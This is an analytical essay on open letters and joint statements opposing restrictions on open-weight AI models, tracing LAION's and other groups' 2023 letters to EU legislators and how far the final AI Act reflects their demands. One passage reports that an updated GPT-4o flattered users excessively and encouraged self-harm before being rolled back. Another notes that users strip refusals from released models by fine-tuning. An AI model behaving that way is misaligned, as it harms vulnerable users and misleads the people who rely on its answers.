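# Open letters and joint statements opposing restrictions on open AI models

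## What these letters are and how their effect can be measured

Since 2023, researchers, companies, civil-society groups and investors have signed open letters asking governments not to restrict AI models that anyone can download. They run from *An Open Letter to the European Parliament*, which the German research non-profit LAION published in April 2023, to *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a 2026 industry letter on Microsoft's website that more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August 2026. Most are sign-on letters, public texts to which people or organisations add their names, often after publication.

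### Open, open-weight and closed models

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, so people can use the model only through the developer's app or API (a connection that lets other software send requests). The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download the weights and run them, though it may withhold other things.

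Open-source AI is a stricter and disputed label. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on advanced AI, lists seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to releases of weights, data and code with no limits on use. Meta's Llama models fall between these extremes. People can download the weights, but Meta attaches restrictive licence conditions and does not release the training code, so specialists typically do not count Llama as open source. In October 2024, the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, issued a definition for AI that covers the parameters, the training software and the data. According to InfoQ (2024), developers must describe in detail where the data came from and how they selected, labelled and processed it, but they need not release all of the raw data, some of which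 they have no right to distribute.

The choice of word changes what the signatories are asking for. LAION's signatories meant releases that include data and training code as well as the trained model. The signatories of 2026 wrote about models whose weights anyone can download, a much larger class. The EU's AI Act exempts some systems under "free and open-source licences" without defining such systems, as the legal researcher Iana Kazeeva (2026) notes in *Perspectives for Open Source AI*. Legislators can therefore grant an "open-source exemption" that excludes many downloadable models.

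A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer recall the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the old version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month from the hosting site Hugging Face. A hosting site can remove a model, which deters casual users, but anyone with a saved copy can keep running and sharing it.

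A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can also check who its customers are, look for misuse and cut people off, but it can't do this when a model runs on somebody else's machine. Users can switch off any filters included with the weights, and they can remove the model's own refusals by fine-tuning, which means training it further on examples of their choice. Casper and colleagues report that people have already done this to thousands of text models. The largest models are a partial exception, because running and fine-tuning them takes substantial computing power and skill. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, therefore expect misuse of those models to come mainly from well-resourced actors.

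Both camps accept that release is irreversible. Tse and colleagues, who include staff of the Chinese open-weight developer Z.AI, call this irreversibility a defining feature of the problem, and the signatories of the 2026 letter concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control". The camps disagree about marginal risk, which is the danger an open release adds to that already posed by closed models and existing tools, and about how to weigh it against the benefits. The benefits are considerable. Outside researchers can inspect the model, a hospital can keep patient data on its own premises, and speakers of a small language can adapt a model that no large company would adapt for them.

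### The restrictions that signatories oppose

Some letters concern duties developers must meet before release, such as risk assessment, testing and documentation. LAION's signatories warned that open-source development in Europe could become impossible if the AI Act treated every foundation model (the usual term in 2023 for a model that can do many tasks) as high-risk. These duties are hardest for university groups and volunteer projects to meet, because they have no sales to pay for compliance.

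Others concern liability for derivative models, which are made by modifying an existing model. Under a liability rule, the original developer may be liable for harm that the modified version causes. The people who modify an open model often have "no formal relationship to the original developer", as LAION put it. A company selling access to a closed model can enforce its terms by closing an account, but the developer of an open model who writes the same terms into a licence will seldom find out who has broken them.

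Licensing would go further by requiring developers to get a government's permission before training or releasing certain models. Kazeeva cites researchers who favour licensing, along with fines and liability, because they expect openness to help attackers more than defenders as models grow more capable. She also cites opponents who think the benefits of openness still outweigh the possible harm.

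Bans on foreign models are the newest restriction at issue. According to Tom's Hardware, in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, the 2026 industry letter came out four days after news that officials in the Trump administration were again seeking to ban Chinese models. Such a ban would affect American firms that build on Chinese models as well as the Chinese developers.

Both sides of these disputes appeal to the fact that an open release cannot be undone. It seems unfair to hold a developer responsible for what strangers do with copies of a model it cannot control. But there is also a stronger case for checking a model before release if nobody can repair a mistake afterward. Tse and colleagues take the second view, and want capability tests before an open release to trigger a warning earlier than they would for a closed model.

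### Where a letter can reach a bill

An EU law begins as a proposal from the European Commission. Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, each examine the proposal and may amend it, and the law passes only if both adopt the same text, as the Council of the EU explains. In Parliament, a lead committee appoints a rapporteur, who drafts Parliament's report and speaks for it on the proposal, according to the European Parliament's *The Ordinary Legislative Procedure*. This is a good time to send a letter that suggests exact wording, since one known person is drafting the report. Letters can also go to national governments while the Council settles its position, or to the negotiators in the trilogue, the closed talks in which Parliament, Council and Commission agree on the final text. Most of the bargaining ends in the trilogue. In the 2019–2024 term, Parliament and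 the Council adopted 86% of proposals at first reading, a pattern that the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) links to trilogues. For the AI Act, the Commission made its proposal in 2021, the Council took its position in December 2022 and Parliament in June 2023, and the negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023. A letter sent in April 2023 therefore reached Parliament while members could still rewrite their own text, but by the autumn only the trilogue remained.

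In California a member of the Assembly or the Senate introduces a bill and remains its author, with a large say over amendments. Policy committees hear it first. Their staff publish an analysis that lists the organisations for and against, so a letter that arrives in time becomes part of the file that members read before they vote. A bill that would cost the state money then goes to the appropriations committee, which can hold it back or demand changes before letting it through. After a floor vote the second chamber repeats the process, and the first must accept any amendments. The governor then signs the bill, vetoes it or lets it become law without a signature. The legislature can override a veto with two-thirds of each chamber but very rarely does, so opponents who have lost every vote can still try to persuade the governor to veto the bill. Influence is easier to measure in California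 than in the EU, where trilogue negotiators meet in private. California's legislature publishes each amended version of a bill with its date, and a governor who vetoes a bill must give reasons in writing.

### Demands, addressees and signatures

A letter's effect is much easier to measure when the letter makes a precise request. On 14 April 2023, two weeks before its own letter came out, LAION joined seven other organisations, including Creative Commons, GitHub and Hugging Face, in writing to the AI Act's rapporteurs. The draft Act exempted many open-source systems but not general-purpose ones. Open Future's *Open source community letter to the rapporteurs* (2023) asks for the exemption to cover those too, unless somebody uses them commercially or in a high-risk setting. Readers can compare this request with the text that Parliament adopted in June.

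The 2026 industry letter names no addressee. Its signatories urge "policymakers" to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and to widen access to computing power, without naming a bill, a clause or a sum. Since they do not define "premature", almost any outcome short of a ban would satisfy them, so such an outcome is weak evidence that the letter had influence. General statements may still change which positions officials consider respectable, but that effect leaves few traces in a legal text. LAION's own letter combines specific and general requests. It went to the members of the European Parliament with three recommendations, and one of them, public supercomputing facilities for AI research, is much easier to check than the request for rules "proportional to risk".

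Signatures need the same care. An institution that signs commits its name and often its lobbyists, while a professor who signs speaks for one person, even if a famous university is listed beside the signature. LAION's list includes both the German AI Association, which has more than 400 member companies, and individuals such as the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. Counting the association as one signatory understates its weight, but counting it as 400 includes companies that never signed. Totals also depend on when they are counted. The 2026 letter began with 25 companies and passed 270 within ten days, and most of those who joined later had no visible part in drafting it.

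### Three ways to measure influence

Influence means that an actor's wishes helped to cause an outcome, and political scientists have no direct way to measure it. In *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, Andreas Dür (2008) sorts their methods into three approaches.

Preference attainment compares what a group wanted with what the final decision contains. The method needs little more than public documents, and it captures the results of private as well as public lobbying. But it doesn't establish causation, because a group can get everything it wanted without having contributed to the outcome (Oeri, Rinscheid and Kachi, *Lobbying Influence*, 2021). *Structural lobbying power* (2026) provides evidence that this happens. It draws on a survey of interest-group leaders in eight European polities and finds that larger organisations report getting more of what they want even when they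 lobby little. Preference attainment may therefore overstate the effect of any letter signed by a large company such as Microsoft or Nvidia.

Process tracing reconstructs the steps between a group's effort and the decision: who met whom, which draft changed, when, and in whose words. Done well, it lets a researcher test rival explanations. But the record usually has gaps, and Dür warns that a researcher who applies the method strictly may mistake a lack of evidence for proof that nothing happened. Interviews fill some gaps, though lobbyists have reason to exaggerate their influence and officials to deny it.

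Researchers measure attributed influence by asking interest groups, their peers or outside experts who influenced an outcome. The method is simple and can cover every channel of influence at once, but it measures perceptions. Dür notes that in European trade policy, non-governmental organisations and business lobbyists each complain of the other's power. Oeri and colleagues add that peers and experts may overrate activities they can easily see. Open letters are among the most visible forms of lobbying, so their influence may be overrated.

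The choice of method can reverse a finding. Oeri and colleagues surveyed 312 organisations and other stakeholders in Swiss energy policy and assessed their influence using both kinds of measure. Those with bigger political budgets were rated more influential by themselves and their peers, but attained fewer of their preferences. Dür advises combining methods, since preference attainment tends to overestimate influence and process tracing tends to underestimate it.

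Suppose a letter makes five demands about a draft law, and the legislature later passes the law.

| Demand | In the draft before the letter? | In the final law? | Change the letter may have caused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt research models | Yes | Yes | None |
| Lighter paperwork for small firms | Yes | Yes | None |
| No liability for derivative models | No | Yes | One at most |
| Public computing for universities | No | No | None |
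| A two-year delay | No | No | None |

Simple preference attainment gives a score of three out of five, and the signatories could truthfully announce that the law meets most of their demands. But two of those three demands were already in the draft before they wrote, so the letter can account for one change at most. Bernhagen, Dür and Marshall (2014), in *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially*, found in real data that assessments of success similarly depend on whether the researcher takes account of the reversion point, the situation that would hold if no decision were made.

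The liability clause might have changed even without the letter. Animal Ask, a group that researches strategy for animal-welfare campaigns, separates a policy's baseline chance of passing from the effect of lobbying. Its reviewers found only one study that isolates the effect of lobbying. For a single clause, the practical approach is to check whether the change came after the letter, whether the new wording resembles the letter's, and who else was pressing for the same change. The signatories could also have had influence without changing the text, if somebody had tried to strike the research exemption and the letter helped to save it.

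A letter's effect should be measured from the text as it stood on the day the letter was sent. The eight organisations that wrote to the AI Act's rapporteurs on 14 April 2023 were already discussing an open-source exemption in the draft before them, so neither their letter nor LAION's two weeks later can have caused the exemption to exist. The letters might have affected its scope, and earlier, quieter lobbying by the same groups may have contributed to it. Kazeeva dates the exemption to the deal of December 2023, which would make it look like a possible gain for every letter sent that spring. The later sections apply this test to each campaign.

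## Letters to EU legislators from researchers and open-source groups, April to September 2023

### The drafts in spring 2023

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act focused on what people use AI for. It put most of its duties on high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, and these applied once somebody placed a system on the market or put it into service. In EU product law, making something available on the market means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. Putting it into service means supplying it to a user for first use, or using it oneself. Six organisations pointed out in a joint position paper of July 2023, *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, that the proposal left open-source models outside the Act unless somebody built them into a high-risk system.

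The Council changed that in December 2022. It added a category of "general purpose AI systems", applied many of the high-risk requirements to them, and defined the category to include systems released as open-source software. Brookings (2022) had warned against such a change that August, arguing that legal liability would undermine the development of open-source models. According to Open Future's *Undermining the foundation of open source AI?* (2023), neither the Commission's text nor the Council's contained any provisions on open-source development. That is true in that neither text treated open releases differently from closed products, but the Council's did mention open source, to make clear that its rules covered it.

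Parliament's members wrote the first exemption. On 11 May 2023, the committees for the internal market and for civil liberties adopted a version of the Act in which Article 2(5e) exempted "AI components provided under free and open-source licences". A component lost the exemption if a provider supplied it as part of a high-risk system, a prohibited one, or one with transparency duties, such as a chatbot or a deepfake generator. The exemption excluded all foundation models, which the draft defined as models trained on broad data at scale, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. By the count in the July position paper, several hundred open models already fitted this definition.

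A new Article 28b listed duties that providers of foundation models had to meet before making a model available on the market or putting it into service, whether they sold access to it or released it under an open-source licence. These included reducing foreseeable risks and keeping technical documentation for ten years. Paul Keller, an analyst at Open Future, judged that all but the largest developers would find it very difficult to comply, partly because of vague wording such as "appropriate", which he counted six times in the article.

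The draft was also unclear about who had to comply with Article 28b. Recital 12b stated that developing open-source components together, or posting them on an open repository, should not count as placing them on the market or putting them into service. Recitals explain a law's purpose but are not legally binding. A volunteer group that posted a foundation model on Hugging Face might therefore owe every duty in Article 28b or none, depending on how much weight a court gave the recital. Open Future noticed the conflict on the day of the committee vote and expected that the trilogue negotiators could fix it.

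### LAION's letter of 28 April

LAION sent its first letter to about nine members of the European Parliament on 28 April, according to Hahn in *Top researchers on the AI Act*, an article for the German technology site heise. Its supporters were the German AI Association, ELLIS (a European network of AI research laboratories) and 27 individuals. Of the individuals, 25 worked or studied at universities and research institutes. They included Schmidhuber and Sepp Hochreiter, who invented the LSTM, a once-dominant type of neural network, and Bernhard Schölkopf, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. The other two were Jörg Bienert, the head of the AI association, and an engineer at Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives web pages.

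The list contains some double counting. Bienert signed alongside the association he ran, and Schölkopf alongside ELLIS, which he chaired. The list identifies Jenia Jitsev as a laboratory leader at the Jülich research centre but omits that Jitsev had also co-founded LAION. Few of the individuals had an obvious commercial interest. Three listed a post at a company: Schmidhuber at NNAISENSE, Bienert at Alexander Thamm and Wil van der Aalst at Celonis. A fourth, Robin Rombach, had co-developed Stable Diffusion, an open image generator trained on LAION's data. The companies in the German AI Association had more at stake, since a firm that can't afford to train a large model can still build on an open one.

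The signatories argued that open-source AI is safer, because researchers and authorities can audit a model when they have its data and code. They also argued that it helps competition, because small firms can use open models "instead of relying on a handful of large firms", and that it protects sensitive data, because organisations need not send the data to a supplier. On sovereignty, they concluded that if Europe made open development too hard, it might pass a "point-of-no-return" and depend on foreign firms for basic infrastructure.

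Good evidence supports the safety argument, and LAION and its partners set out some of it in their July letter. When users of Lensa, an app that turns photographs into portraits, found that it sexualised women, a reporter searched the public dataset behind the underlying model and identified specific images that contributed to this. Nobody outside the company could have done the same with a closed model. But the reporter needed the training data, and most of the models people download come without it. The signatories also described what auditors can do with an open model without mentioning misuse, such as fraud, or that a released model cannot be recalled.

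Their first demand was that open-source developers be able to comply with the Act at reasonable cost, with exemptions "where appropriate" from rules designed for closed models offered as a service. They also asked for requirements proportional to risk and a new definition of general-purpose AI. Jitsev told Hahn that the existing definition would cover a large part of current AI, including ordinary image-analysis systems. LAION's co-founder Christoph Schuhmann blamed the physicist Max Tegmark, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Tegmark had spoken at a parliamentary hearing on the Act in March 2022, and Hahn reports that some of the institute's vocabulary appeared in a draft.

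The last demand was for public supercomputers on which researchers could train and study large open models. Jitsev explained to Hahn that the machines had to be in one place, because slow connections between sites would make training take months or more than a year instead of weeks. Schuhmann estimated that a cluster with 25,000 specialised chips, roughly what outsiders thought GPT-4 had needed, would cost about €2 billion, and he wanted Europe to aim for 100,000 chips. LAION had started a separate petition for such a facility that April, and it collected 3,627 signatures, according to The Decoder's *LAION releases new open source models and calls for EU regulations*. The AI Act was poorly suited to this request because it sets rules for products, while money for supercomputers comes from budgets.

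Two weeks later, the committees adopted a version without the blanket high-risk label that the signatories had feared. Recital 60g, which Stability AI's *The AI Act should promote grassroots innovation in open models* reproduces, states that the duties on foundation models "do not amount to considering foundation models as high risk". Article 28b set out a separate, shorter list of duties. It still included a quality management system and registration in an EU database, which are typical duties for high-risk products, so the practical concern about small developers remained.

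LAION's letter probably did little to shape that version. Zuzanna Warso of Open Future noted on 2 May, in *Concerns Over the Impact of the AI Act on Open-Source R&D* (2023), that members had agreed on Parliament's position just before the letter came out. She described the exemption for open-source components and predicted that it would exclude foundation models. The committees adopted that design, which left out LAION's main request, an exemption covering foundation models. The full Parliament approved it on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. According to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023), the text had not changed since the committee vote.

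Warso's article also replied to the letter. Open Future supported LAION's supercomputer petition and shared its worry about small developers. But Warso thought that foundation models carry risks that "cannot be fully addressed at the application level", so developers have to deal with them during research and development. She also wanted any protection for open source drafted carefully enough that malicious actors could not exploit it. Nine days later Keller turned this position into a proposal that all foundation models, including open ones, meet basic requirements, and that those deployed at scale or sold commercially meet further ones.

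### The position paper of July

Keller's two tiers became the centre of the joint position paper that Creative Commons, EleutherAI, GitHub, Hugging Face, LAION and Open Future published on 26 July. No individuals signed it. EleutherAI and LAION train and release open models and datasets. Creative Commons writes the licences that many people use to share their work, and Open Future is a think tank. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, and Hugging Face are companies that host other people's code and models. At the time, Hugging Face hosted more than 250,000 models, and GitHub nearly 1.8 million machine-learning projects. Both companies had a direct commercial interest in rules that would not deter people from uploading.

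The six addressed the trilogue negotiators and made five requests, nearly all tied to a numbered provision in Parliament's text. They first asked for a definition of "AI components", which Article 2(5e) exempted without defining. Developers could not tell whether the exemption covered datasets, training scripts, finished models or all three.

They also wanted the articles themselves to protect collaborative development and public repositories, as Recital 12b already did. Other EU laws offered precedents. The 2019 Copyright Directive exempted open-source development platforms from having to filter uploads, and the drafts of two later laws, on product liability and on the security of digital products, exempted open-source software supplied outside a commercial transaction. In both drafts, manufacturers were responsible for the compliance of any product in which they used a free component. The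 six asked for the same division of responsibility in AI, so that a volunteer would have no obligations to a company that used the volunteer's model.

The six also asked for a broader research exemption. Parliament's Article 2(5d) exempted research and testing before a system reached the market, but not "testing in real world conditions". Researchers often put a new model online as a demonstration so that outsiders can look for faults, and the six feared this would count as real-world testing. They preferred the Council's exemption for research and development, which they thought would allow limited demonstrations. Parliament's restriction was meant to stop companies from calling a product a pilot project and trying it on people without the Act's safeguards, a concern of civil-society groups that Open Future had explained in May. The six acknowledged the loophole and asked only for "limited"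 testing, but did not suggest where the limit should be.

They supported Parliament's plan for an AI Office, a new EU body to coordinate enforcement, and asked that it consult open-source developers. This was the least controversial of the five requests and the easiest to grant without changing developers' obligations.

The request about foundation models mattered most. The six proposed to divide the duties in Article 28b as follows.

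| Duty in Article 28b | Foundation models that would owe it under the July proposal |
|---|---|
| Identify and reduce foreseeable risks; document those that remain (2a) | All on the market or in service |
| Use only datasets under suitable governance, with checks for bias (2b) | All on the market or in service |
| Reach appropriate levels of performance, safety and cybersecurity, and test for them (2c) | Commercial models, or those above a threshold |
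| Reduce energy use and make it measurable (2d) | Commercial models, or those above a threshold |
| Write technical documentation and instructions for use (2e) | All on the market or in service |
| Set up a quality management system (2f) | Commercial models, or those above a threshold |
| Register the model in an EU database (2g) | Commercial models, or those above a threshold |
| Keep the documentation for ten years (3) | Commercial models, or those above a threshold |
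| For generative models: disclose AI use, guard against illegal output, summarise copyrighted training data (4) | All on the market or in service |

The AI Office would set the threshold and review it periodically. The six did not suggest a figure or say whether the threshold should be based on computing power, users or something else.

Their reasons came from the way volunteer projects work. EleutherAI and its co-signatories called the quality management system the biggest obstacle, because it depends on having a finished product and staff who know the law. Projects that run on borrowed computers can't measure the electricity they use. It is also unclear who would keep documents for a decade when a project has no legal existence. EleutherAI was a loose group of volunteers for almost three years before it became an organisation. These reasons describe EleutherAI convincingly but apply much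 less to a large company that releases its weights. The six signatories dealt with this by drawing the line at commercial use rather than openness.

The six feared that Article 28b(2a) would force developers to hire outside auditors, but the legal text didn't support this objection. The article called for appropriate methods, "such as with the involvement of independent experts", which mentions outside experts only as an example. The six also placed this duty in their lower tier, which would apply to every foundation model on the market, so they can't have thought it unworkable.

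Open projects already perform most of the duties that the six accepted for everyone. They need documentation to attract contributors, and many publish their data. A public summary of copyrighted training data would be a much bigger concession for a closed developer. (The final Act requires this summary from open developers too, according to a recital quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.) The duty to guard against illegal output is harder to reconcile with openness because users can remove a released model's refusals, a problem the six did not address.

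Two of the co-signatories insisted that they were not asking to be exempted from the law. Creative Commons' *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* (2023) concedes that open-source AI "can also make harmful uses of AI more accessible", a point missing from LAION's April letter. Open Future's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* (2023) calls the rules for foundation models "very welcome" and rules out a full exemption for open ones. Yet two of the requests together come close to a full exemption for non-commercial projects. The lower tier would cover only models on the market or in service, and the six also wanted the Act to declare that posting a component on a public repository is neither. If a foundation model counts as a component, a group that only posted one would have no obligations. Whether it does depends on the definition of "component", which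 the six asked for but did not supply.

### LAION's letter of September

LAION wrote to Parliament again on 21 September, this time with 30 named supporters, including the nine members of the ELLIS board, who signed as a board. Ten of the 30 had also signed in April, so the two letters together had 47 different supporters. The German AI Association did not sign the September letter. Five of the September supporters were founders, members or volunteers of LAION, and three were doctoral students. Four held posts at AI companies, including Yann LeCun, the chief AI scientist at Meta, which had released its Llama 2 models for download that July.

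LAION's *Recommendations to the EU Parliament regarding the EU AI Act* repeats the arguments about innovation and sovereignty. It adds that outside researchers can reproduce experiments on open models but not closed ones, and that open releases save energy because laboratories no longer need to train near-identical models from scratch. Schölkopf had made the energy point to Hahn in the spring. It is plausible, but the signatories gave no figures for it.

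They also claimed that open models are "inherently safer than closed-source counterparts" and cited the Linux operating system as proof that many people inspecting the code will find and fix flaws. Software is a weak analogy because engineers can usually understand ordinary software by reading its source code, but to understand an AI system they also need to know how its developers trained it. The July paper makes this point, which LAION itself had endorsed two months earlier. Repairs differ too, because some users will prefer the uncorrected model and keep it. Open source has had serious security failures, including the flaw in the widely used Log4j software that Hahn mentioned in her report on the April letter.

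The two recommendations were new. LAION and its supporters wanted lawmakers to regulate "primarily" the applications built on open models rather than the models themselves. They also wanted the EU to give companies incentives to publish their foundation models. A company would release its general model and keep the rights to versions tuned for particular industries, much as some software firms give away a basic product and charge for the advanced one. The signatories added that developers train many of these models on public data and so have a moral obligation to keep them open.

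LAION had signed a different position in July. It had agreed then that every foundation model on the market should meet four groups of duties under Article 28b, and that commercial models, open or not, should meet all of the article's duties. In September it wanted a regime that "distinctly favors" open models and left most duties to whoever built an application. The word "primarily" allows for some rules on models, so the two documents do not directly contradict each other, but a negotiator could not have satisfied both. None of LAION's five partners from July appeared among the September supporters.

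The incentive proposal also suited Meta, which employed LeCun, one of the letter's supporters. The Decoder observed that Meta already seemed to be following the suggested strategy with Llama, while Google, OpenAI and Microsoft kept their models closed. A subsidy for open releases would have rewarded Meta for something it was already doing. But LeCun had long argued for open research, and his signature is not evidence that Meta had any part in the letter. LAION did not specify a subsidy, a tax break or a change to any article, so it is hard to say what Parliament could have done in response, and in any case only the trilogue remained by then.

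Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, sent lawmakers a much more precise version of the same idea, with its amendments set beside Parliament's wording. It proposed to limit Article 28b to foundation models intended for high-risk systems. Providers of other models on the market would only have to make their "best efforts" to follow general principles such as transparency and fairness, and models shared non-commercially would fall outside the Act. A company that sold an image generator for low-risk uses would have been exempt from Article 28b, whereas the July proposal would have applied the whole article to any commercial image generator.

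### The case for regulating models under any licence

Other groups were pressing the same legislators to keep duties on the models themselves. In mid-April, two weeks before LAION's first letter, the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, worked with researchers from several other organisations to release a policy brief on general-purpose AI. More than 50 institutions and individuals signed it, arguing that such AI carries serious risks and that the Act must not exempt it. Open Future's *AI Now Institute policy brief on GPAI* (2023) notes that the brief does not treat open source separately.

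The brief's signatories wanted regulation "throughout the product cycle, not just at the application layer". The original developer chooses the training data and the design, and a firm that builds a product on the model may be unable to check or correct either. A law aimed only at uses would then make that firm responsible for the developer's decisions. This argument against LAION's September position is strong when the model is closed, but weaker when the model is released with its data and training code. The firm can at least examine those, although retraining a large model to remove a fault may cost more than it can afford.

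Misuse is another reason to place duties on the developer. A criminal who downloads a model will not comply with rules for applications, so a check before release may be the only way for the law to have any effect. None of the three open-source documents contains a direct answer to this argument. The July paper comes closest, because its lower tier would require developers of models on the market to assess and reduce foreseeable risks.

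The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argued in *An EU AI Act that works for people and society* (2023) that Article 4c of the Council's draft would let the developer of a general-purpose system avoid responsibility with a standard legal disclaimer, and asked negotiators to drop the article. The Future of Life Institute (2023) sent the negotiators a definition of general-purpose AI that covered systems regardless of how their developers supplied them, "including as open-source software". It also wanted the AI Office to discuss planned releases of increasingly sophisticated systems with their developers.

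The two sides overlapped more than the letters suggest. The Mozilla Foundation lists its own Maximilian Gahntz and Hugging Face's Irene Solaiman among those who led the April brief, and Hugging Face signed the July paper. Mozilla opposed any exemption for general-purpose AI but also warned that some proposals would discourage open-source releases and burden community projects. It wanted each obligation to fall on whoever was best placed to meet it. The July paper can be read as an attempt to work out which obligations a volunteer project could meet.

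## What the EU AI Act took from the letters

### The open-source provisions in the final Act

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 with four provisions that treat open-source developers more leniently than others. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* cautions that these exemptions are "not blank cheques". How they apply depends largely on the Act's distinction between models and systems. A general-purpose AI model (GPAI model) is roughly what Parliament's draft had called a foundation model. A system is a working application, such as ChatGPT, which runs on OpenAI's GPT models.

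Article 2(12) has the widest wording, but it covers only AI systems. As quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, the Act "does not apply to AI systems released under free and open-source licences". The exemption does not cover systems that are high-risk, have a prohibited use, or fall under Article 50, which sets transparency duties for chatbots and software that generates text, images, audio or video. Other systems, such as spam filters, already have almost no duties under the Act, so their developers gain very little from the exemption. Kazeeva also finds the Act's open-source exemptions very limited.

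Article 25(4) requires a company that builds a high-risk system to sign agreements with its suppliers to get the information and help it needs. Someone who has only published a tool or component under a free licence doesn't have to sign one, unless what they published is a GPAI model. Recital 89 repeats this exclusion.

Articles 53(2) and 54(6) matter most to model developers. They apply to a GPAI model if its licence lets people access, use, modify and distribute it, and if the developer publishes the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. The table shows the resulting duties.

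| Duty | Open model without systemic risk | Open model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities, including training and test results | Exempt | Owed |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Exempt | Owed |
| A policy for complying with EU copyright law | Owed | Owed |
| A public summary of the training content | Owed | Owed |
| A representative in the EU, for developers based elsewhere | Exempt | Owed |
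| Model evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | Does not apply | Owed |

Developers of ordinary open models still have two duties concerning training data. They must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the data. The European Commission's *Recital 104* explains that an open release doesn't necessarily reveal much about the data or about how the developer respected copyright. Under the policy, a developer must identify and respect rights holders' opt-outs from data mining. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires the summary to be "sufficiently detailed" and to follow a template from the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these rules. Like other developers, open developers must also cooperate with the authorities.

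A model with systemic risk loses the whole exemption. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, and the Commission can add others on grounds such as their performance or number of users. Castro's *The EU’s AI Act Creates Regulatory Complexity for Open-Source AI* reproduces a recital under which a developer should notify the AI Office within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. Early notice is especially important for planned open releases, according to the recital, because the rules may be harder to enforce after publication. So the EU's legislators treated the irreversibility of open release as a reason for more scrutiny, as supporters of regulation had done.

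In August 2025 this affected few developers. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), a guide on Hugging Face, gave no example of a systemic-risk model under a free licence.

### The demands and the final text

The next table sets the 2023 demands beside the Act. The last column compares each request with the outcome, whoever brought the outcome about.

| Demand | Draft before the letter | Final Act | Result |
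|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt open general-purpose models (eight organisations and LAION, April) | Exemption for open-source components, but not for these models | Articles 53(2) and 54(6): relief from three duties, lost at systemic risk | Partly met |
| No blanket high-risk treatment (LAION, April) | Council applied many high-risk rules; Parliament had agreed on a separate list | Separate duties for models | Met |
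| A new definition of general-purpose AI (LAION, April) | Council's broad definition of general-purpose systems | Article 3(63): models with "significant generality" | Partly met |
| Public supercomputers for research (LAION, April) | Nothing | Nothing | Refused |
| Define "AI components" (six organisations, July) | No definition | Recital 103: software and data, including models | Met |
| Protect repositories and joint development in the articles (July) | Recital 12b: neither counts as placing on the market | Recital 103: posting on a repository is not in itself monetisation; Article 25(4) protects component makers | Partly met |
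| Allow limited real-world testing (July) | Council exempted research; Parliament excluded real-world testing | Article 2(6) exempts purely scientific work; Article 2(8) still excludes real-world testing | Partly met |
| An AI Office that consults open-source developers (July) | AI Office in Parliament's text | AI Office, with no reserved role for them | Partly met |
| Two tiers of duties for models (July) | One list for all foundation models | Articles 53 and 55, divided by systemic risk | Met |
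| Regulate mainly applications (LAION, September) | Article 28b duties on all foundation models | Few duties on ordinary open models, many on systemic-risk ones | Partly met |
| Incentives to publish models (LAION, September) | Nothing | Only the lighter duties in Article 53(2) | Partly met |

The Act met three of the letters' demands, partly met seven and refused one, but several of these results were already in the drafts. Parliament's members had agreed on a separate list of duties for foundation models just before LAION wrote, and the AI Office was in Parliament's text before the July paper. The research exemption came from the Council. On repositories, the signatories ended up with less than they started with, because the final recital states only that posting a component does not in itself count as making money from it.

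The letters are therefore most likely to have influenced the tiers, the definition of components and the partial exemption for GPAI models. The tiers also differ from the July proposal, in which Creative Commons and its five co-signatories wanted the heavier duties to apply to commercial models and to those above some threshold. Under the final Act, a company can sell a model and stay in the lower tier, provided the model isn't classed as a systemic risk.

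The Act also requires less of ordinary models than the six had offered, which was risk assessment and data quality checks for every foundation model on the market. The final text requires risk assessment only for systemic-risk models, and Article 53 contains no general duty to check training data for bias. Lawmakers also dropped the quality management system, which the six had called the biggest obstacle, for all GPAI models, open or closed. Since the six got more relief than they asked for, they probably had help from somebody who wanted more.

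### From the October trilogue to the December deal

The first sign of a tiered approach in the trilogue came at the meetings of 2 and 3 October 2023, when the Commission orally suggested "a two-tier compromise solution". Open Future's *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023) takes this from a newsletter that quoted the news service Contexte. Practices such as documentation and testing would apply to all foundation models, and further duties such as evaluation or outside audits would apply to those with a significant impact. The Commission planned to present the option to member states on 6 October.

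Open Future thought this resembled the July paper. The structure is similar, but Open Future had co-written the paper, and Contexte's sources did not say where the Commission got the idea. One source mentioned size as a possible dividing line, whereas the July paper had also proposed counting commercial use.

Spain, which held the Council presidency, then circulated a three-tier plan. The lowest tier set transparency requirements for all foundation models, and the next applied to "very capable" ones, according to the European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023). Negotiators were due to discuss the plan on 24 October. The day before, Creative Commons' *CC and Communia Statement on Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2023) again called for a "balanced and tailored approach" to foundation models. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) reported that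 a deal on tiers seemed within reach after the meeting.

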